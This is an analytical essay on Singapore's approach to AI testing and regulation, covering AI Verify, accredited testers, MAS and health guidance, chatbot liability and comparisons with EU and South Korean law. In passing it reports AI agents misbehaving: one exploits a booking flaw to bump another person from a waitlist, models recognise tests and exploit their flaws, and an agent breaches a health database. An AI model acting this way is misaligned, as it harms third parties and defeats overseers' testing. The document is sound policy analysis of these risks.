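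Catching a failure that occurs on 0.01% of prompts with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 random prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI gave in a guest article in the report. With 10,000, testers would have only a 63% chance of seeing the failure even once. Testers can find failures with fewer prompts by targeting likely weak spots, but then the results no longer show how often ordinary users will meet a problem.

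### Test guides and accredited testers

The pilot continued as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. By May 2026, the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). IMDA also turned the lessons into a voluntary guide, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The guide covers five risks: false answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaked data and prompts designed to defeat an application's safeguards.

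Unlike the first version of AI Verify, the guide asks each organisation to set a pass mark, preferably before testing so that it can't change the mark to suit the results. IMDA leaves the number to the organisation but recommends allowing no failures in benchmark tests for illegal content or topics such as self-harm. Litmus, GovTech's testing service for government chatbots, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. A chatbot could give 80 unsafe answers and still pass, although GovTech would investigate any failure on the most serious topics.

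In October 2026 IMDA added a guide for testing AI agents, telling testers to examine what an agent does throughout a task as well as the final result. AsiaOne reported that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent that exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove someone else from a waiting list. The agent would have passed a test that checked only whether it secured a place.

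The foundation accredited its first five testing firms on the same day: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had been testers in the 2025 pilot. Under its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the foundation checks a firm's technical skill, finances and capacity, and requires it to commit to business activity in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

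Accreditation should help a hospital or small business that can't judge a tester's competence. However, it applies to the testing firm and doesn't certify the systems the firm tests. The foundation warns that an assessment covers only an agreed list of risks at one point in time, so a later update to the model may make the result out of date. Testers are also normally paid by the companies they assess, as financial auditors are, which gives them some reason to be lenient.

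Two testers can still reach different conclusions about the same system. Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, to make benchmarking and red-teaming results easier to reproduce and compare, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

### What the tests miss

These tools mostly test whether an application does its job without causing common kinds of harm. They are not designed to find dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. The 2023 catalogue had a category for extreme risks, but officials found very few tests for frontier models, the most advanced ones, and left the category out of their recommended minimum. The five risks in the Starter Kit don't include extreme risks either.

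That is a reasonable choice for an airport chatbot, since the airport lacks the expertise and access to study the underlying model, but someone else then has to study it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute, a government-backed research body, joined its American and British counterparts in a trial of testing a foundation model, which it describes in *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). This work is separate from AI Verify, and a good AI Verify report does not indicate its outcome.

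A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. The AI Safety Report, which drew on more than 100 experts, found that models increasingly recognise when they are in a test and exploit its flaws, according to Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*. Larger samples wouldn't solve this, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test prompt could pass 92,000 of them as easily as 300.

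More realistic tests would make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, and logs of an agent's actions might reveal misconduct that is not evident from its final answer. IMDA also recommends monitoring applications after release, which could catch behaviour that the tests missed, though possibly only after it has harmed someone.

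## Sector rules, narrow laws and the case against a general AI law

Most companies in Singapore can choose whether to test their AI systems, but they must follow data protection law. In October 2025, MDDI told Parliament that broad legislation, including the data protection, workplace fairness and broadcasting acts, already covered many AI risks. Parliament has also passed some narrower laws, and the finance and health regulators have their own expectations.

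### Statutes that already apply to AI

The Personal Data Protection Act 2012 has the widest reach. A company generally needs consent or a legal exception to use personal data. It must take reasonable steps to secure the data and notify the PDPC within three days of concluding that a breach is serious. Fines can reach 10% of a large company's annual turnover in Singapore. However, one exception lets companies use customers' data to improve their products without asking again. The Act also exempts government agencies and gives people no general right to an explanation of an automated decision.

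The Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act 2024 is much narrower. It bans publishing online election advertising that is digitally faked to show a candidate saying or doing something they didn't, if the fake is realistic enough for some people to believe. The ban runs from the issue of the writ of election until polls close. The returning officer, who runs the election, can order the removal of such advertising, and a social media company that disobeys faces a fine of up to S$1 million. The ban covers fakes made with ordinary editing software as well as AI, but it doesn't cover a deepfake that appears a week before the writ.

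Several statutes deal with online harm more broadly. Under the Online Criminal Harms Act 2023, the authorities can order online services to block accounts, content or websites. For scams and malicious hacking, they can act as soon as they suspect someone is preparing an offence. The Broadcasting Act lets IMDA order social media services to block material such as content that encourages suicide. In November 2025 Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, which lets victims sue and creates a commission that can order the removal of abusive content, including some deepfakes.

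These laws mainly concern how people use AI and what they publish. None requires a developer to test a model before releasing it, so a company could sell a convincing voice-cloning tool without breaking any of them until someone misused it.

The laws the government relies on include one that was not yet in force when MDDI cited it in July 2026. MDDI said that employers using AI would have to comply with the "upcoming" Workplace Fairness Act, which bans discrimination on grounds such as age, race and disability.

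### Guidance for finance and health

MAS issued its final Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026, but they have not yet taken effect. Compliance Week reported an October 2027 deadline, which is the first of two. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and the parts on staff capability and AI life cycle controls apply a year later.

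Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that the guidelines apply to all financial institutions and every type of AI, and that institutions can adjust their approach to their own risks. MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, called this a principles-based approach, according to Fintech News Singapore. A small insurer does not have to copy a large bank's controls, but each institution also has some room to decide that its own risks are low.

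Breaking a MAS guideline is not an offence and carries no fine. But MAS may consider an institution's compliance when judging its risk, and it has strong powers over a bank it considers poorly run. After repeated failures of DBS's digital banking services in 2023, MAS made the bank hold extra capital and barred it from acquiring new businesses for six months. Those measures responded to outages, not AI, but they suggest why a bank is unlikely to treat MAS's expectations as optional.

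Health has a similar mix. Before selling software that diagnoses illness or guides treatment, a company must in most cases register it with the Health Sciences Authority. The Ministry of Health has recently updated its AI in Healthcare Guidelines, which add advice on good practice. A wellness app that makes no medical claims can avoid registration, even if people use it to discuss their symptoms.

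### A bank's customer chatbot

Suppose a bank in Singapore offers a chatbot that runs on another company's language model and can look up a customer's accounts. A customer asks what it would cost to repay a home loan early. The chatbot says there is no fee, the customer repays the loan, and the bank charges S$9,000.

| What the bank should do | Source | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protect personal data and report serious breaches | Personal Data Protection Act | Law |
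| Keep account details confidential | Banking Act | Law |
| Tell MAS about a serious system failure or security incident within an hour of discovering it | MAS notice on technology risk | Law |
| Compensate a customer who relied on a false statement | Contract and tort law | Law, but the customer has to bring a claim |
| Make senior managers responsible for AI risks | MAS AI guidelines | Supervisory expectation from October 2027 |
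| Control the chatbot's risks throughout its life | MAS AI guidelines | Supervisory expectation from October 2028 |
| Adopt the industry's recommended safeguards for generative AI | MAS toolkit and banking association handbook | Voluntary |
| Publish an information card | IMDA's chatbot guidelines | Voluntary |
| Test for false answers and leaked data | IMDA's Starter Kit | Voluntary |

The customer has a reasonable claim for the S$9,000. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Singapore's courts don't have to follow that decision, but they apply similar principles to careless statements. The customer could also go to the Financial Industry Disputes Resolution Centre, which is cheaper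 than suing and can make a decision that binds the bank if the customer accepts it.

CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions are accountable for the AI in their services even when a third party developed or runs it. The guidelines don't settle how responsibility is divided between the bank and the model's developer.

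Most of the practical detail is in the voluntary layer. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes two documents from March 2026, a MAS toolkit with case studies from financial institutions and a handbook on generative AI from the Association of Banks in Singapore. The line between voluntary advice and supervisory expectations is less sharp than it looks in the table, since a supervisor may ask about both.

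The bank may later let the chatbot move money. MAS is working with financial institutions and AI companies on a system that would check an agent's identity and authority before a transaction and record what the agent did, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?' Singapore working on safeguards as adoption grows* (2026). The Business Times journalist Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS will also consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

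A travel agency with the same chatbot would have the same duties under data protection, contract and tort law, but it would not have to meet any of MAS's expectations. Probably no regulator would ask how it had tested the system.

### The argument that AI changes too fast for statutes

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said in September 2026 that safeguards for advanced AI "are still taking shape" and need more research and testing (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). If a statute required a particular safety test that later became obsolete, companies would have to keep paying for it until Parliament changed the law.

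But Parliament can legislate quickly. It passed the ban on election deepfakes about five weeks after the government introduced the bill, while the EU took about three years to adopt its AI Act. Statutes can also set broad duties and leave the technical details to a regulator. CNA's *Singapore laws must keep pace with technologies yet to be invented* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the law minister, Edwin Tong, said Singapore no longer drafted laws only for today's technologies, citing its rules on fake news and cybercrime. Tong wasn't calling for an AI law, but his remark weakens the argument that statutes can't keep up with technology.

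So Teo's argument is better as a point about knowledge than about speed. The government doesn't yet know which safeguards work, and a fast Parliament could pass a bad law sooner. But while officials learn, companies face no penalty for ignoring the guidance. In May 2026 Patrick Tay, a member of Parliament, asked the manpower minister to consider risk assessments, human oversight and penalties for AI in employment "instead of relying on voluntary frameworks". The ministry's *Written answer to PQ on strengthening safeguards for employment-related AI* (2026) noted that countries had taken different approaches and that the EU and the United States had legislated.

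### The argument that harm depends on use

MDDI ties the need for regulation to how AI is used, because the same language model can summarise a menu or advise on a drug dose. A health regulator is better placed than a general AI regulator to judge the drug advice. In October, Teo similarly said that safeguards and human oversight should increase with the potential impact of an AI system's actions (Chee, 2026, *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore’s multi-layered approach*).

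This is a good reason to regulate different uses differently, but a general law can do that too. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and leaves most other software alone.

Relying on sector regulators also leaves gaps between them. For example, the rules for banks and medical devices don't cover a companionship chatbot for lonely teenagers. Online safety law may apply to some of its output, but nobody has to approve the chatbot. MDDI (2026) describes IMDA's transparency guidelines for chatbots as a "voluntary baseline".

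The government's answer is to fill gaps as it finds them, and the election law is good evidence that it can do so before much damage occurs. But elections have fixed rules and an obvious danger. A gap is harder to notice when the harm is gradual or private, as with a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot.

Some newer work cuts across sectors. AsiaOne reports that IMDA is studying with Google, Cloudflare and other companies whether the internet's domain name system could help identify AI agents. It also reports that GovTech is building a register of the agents that public agencies use and the officers responsible for each. The register is internal to government, so private companies' agents won't appear in it.

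### The argument that existing law covers most harms

The chatbot case shows that existing law can work well for a customer who knows what went wrong, has a contract with the company and has lost a definite sum. It works much worse for a job applicant rejected by a ranking system, who may never learn that software was involved, let alone that it treated older applicants unfairly. Without that information, the applicant can't easily use the Workplace Fairness Act, even once it is in force.

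Proving fault can also be difficult. A developer may take every reasonable precaution and its model may still occasionally give dangerous advice. MDDI acknowledged in May 2026 that such risks can persist, so it will have to address them in its consultation on gaps in liability law.

A general AI law wouldn't automatically solve this. The EU's AI Act doesn't itself give an injured person a right to damages. A separate EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes producers liable for defective software without proof of fault. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help the bank customer. Singapore could adopt a similar liability rule, or give rejected applicants a right to an explanation, without passing a general AI law.

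### The argument that trust speeds adoption

Teo's fullest argument for safeguards is that people won't rely on a technology they don't trust. She compared AI to civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations give passengers the confidence to board, and said that "in time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI", as Lee reports.

But airlines can't choose whether to follow aviation safety rules. If the comparison holds, it supports binding rules at least as well as voluntary ones. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, came close to saying so at the United Nations in September 2026, when he argued that "rules do not stop us or slow us down" and that they give people the confidence to move faster (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

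Balakrishnan was talking about international rules and Teo about a future regime, so neither contradicted current policy. Aviation regulators built their rules over decades, often after crashes. The government could reasonably say that AI is at an earlier stage, but that would repeat the argument about knowledge rather than add a separate one about trust.

### The argument from Singapore's size

A small trading country has good reason to avoid rules that conflict with those of larger markets. In a parliamentary reply of November 2023, reproduced in the Leader of the Opposition's *Government’s Approach and Policy on Governing Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023), the government said that international alignment gave businesses and citizens more certainty. It cited work with a US standards agency to map AI Verify onto the American framework for managing AI risks.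 With that mapping, a company that has followed one framework can reuse much of its work for the other.

Singapore's size matters even more for frontier models, because foreign companies develop nearly all of them. K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, said in October 2026 that "we are all now dependent on these major tech companies". He wanted them to warn governments early and, after an incident, to say immediately what had happened, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). An OpenAI agent had breached an Australian health database in June, and the Australian government did not disclose the breach until September.

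No sector regulator in Singapore is responsible for this kind of risk at its source. MAS can supervise a bank's use of a model, and the Cyber Security Agency can help defend the systems the model might attack, but neither decides whether the model is safe to release. On 28 October Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, and that near misses may not trigger existing reporting requirements. He proposed a pilot in which interested countries would agree on incident types and share information securely, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Countries would still need to get the information from the companies.

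Singapore's main domestic response is its AI Safety Institute, which the government created in 2024 by giving the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. By testing advanced models, the institute gives Singapore some expertise of its own, which the country needs whether or not it legislates. But the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release, so it depends on developers' cooperation.

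The government has also tried to influence what researchers study. In April 2025 more than 100 participants from industry, universities and government met in Singapore at a forum on AI safety. The resulting Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities divides technical research into three areas: assessing risks, building systems that behave reliably, and monitoring and controlling them after release. This research is useful if the main obstacle to good rules is that nobody knows how to test these systems, but the Consensus doesn't commit any developer to use the results.

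Singapore has backed stronger AI rules abroad than it has adopted at home. In September 2026 it joined the EU and about 20 other countries in a declaration that, Garekar reports, calls for binding international oversight of frontier models in place of corporate self-regulation. Balakrishnan also suggested a UN framework convention, a treaty that sets general principles and leaves details for later agreements. The two positions aren't necessarily inconsistent, since an international rule could bind developers that a Singaporean statute might not reach. But a treaty could take many years, and Singapore has some leverage now because several of these developers have offices there and OpenAI has promised a laboratory. A duty to report serious incidents to the government would probably not drive them away, especially if they already have to report such incidents to the EU.

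### The EU and South Korea

The EU has banned some uses of AI, including social scoring, since February 2025. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, and developers of the most capable models have also had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. These rules make someone responsible for frontier risks, which Singapore's model does not do.

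The EU's experience with high-risk uses better supports Singapore's case. The main duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. One reason was that the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. A bank's ordinary customer chatbot is not on the high-risk list. For such a chatbot, the Act mainly requires making clear to customers that they are talking to a machine, which Singapore only recommends.

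South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when a service relies on generative AI and must label deepfakes. They have further duties, including human oversight, for "high-impact" systems in fields such as health, hiring and lending. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must manage safety risks. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about US$20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

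A large company in Singapore could therefore pay far more for a data breach than a company in South Korea would for breaking the AI law. However, South Korea's law covers companies that no sector regulator supervises, and it shows that a country outside the biggest markets can pass a light AI law without waiting for an international agreement.

### Whether Singapore has ruled out a general law

Singapore has put off deciding whether to pass a general AI law. The 2026 update to the national AI strategy says the government will "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". Alex Yeo, a member of Parliament, quoted this line to MDDI, which answered in July that it would "continue to study the appropriate regulatory stance for AI".

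Ministers have used firmer language since then. On 6 October Teo said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026), which also notes that Singapore's government agencies had not reported an attack by an unsupervised AI agent. The next day Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said the government was reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for agents, CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports. On 4 November Jasmin Lau told Parliament that the government would first build on emerging standards and then assess whether something like a national registry of agents was needed.

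"Safeguards" and "frameworks" could mean more voluntary guidance, and none of the three promised a bill or gave a date. These statements and the government's past practice suggest that it is more likely to impose a binding duty for one high-risk use, such as agents that make payments, than to pass a general AI law.
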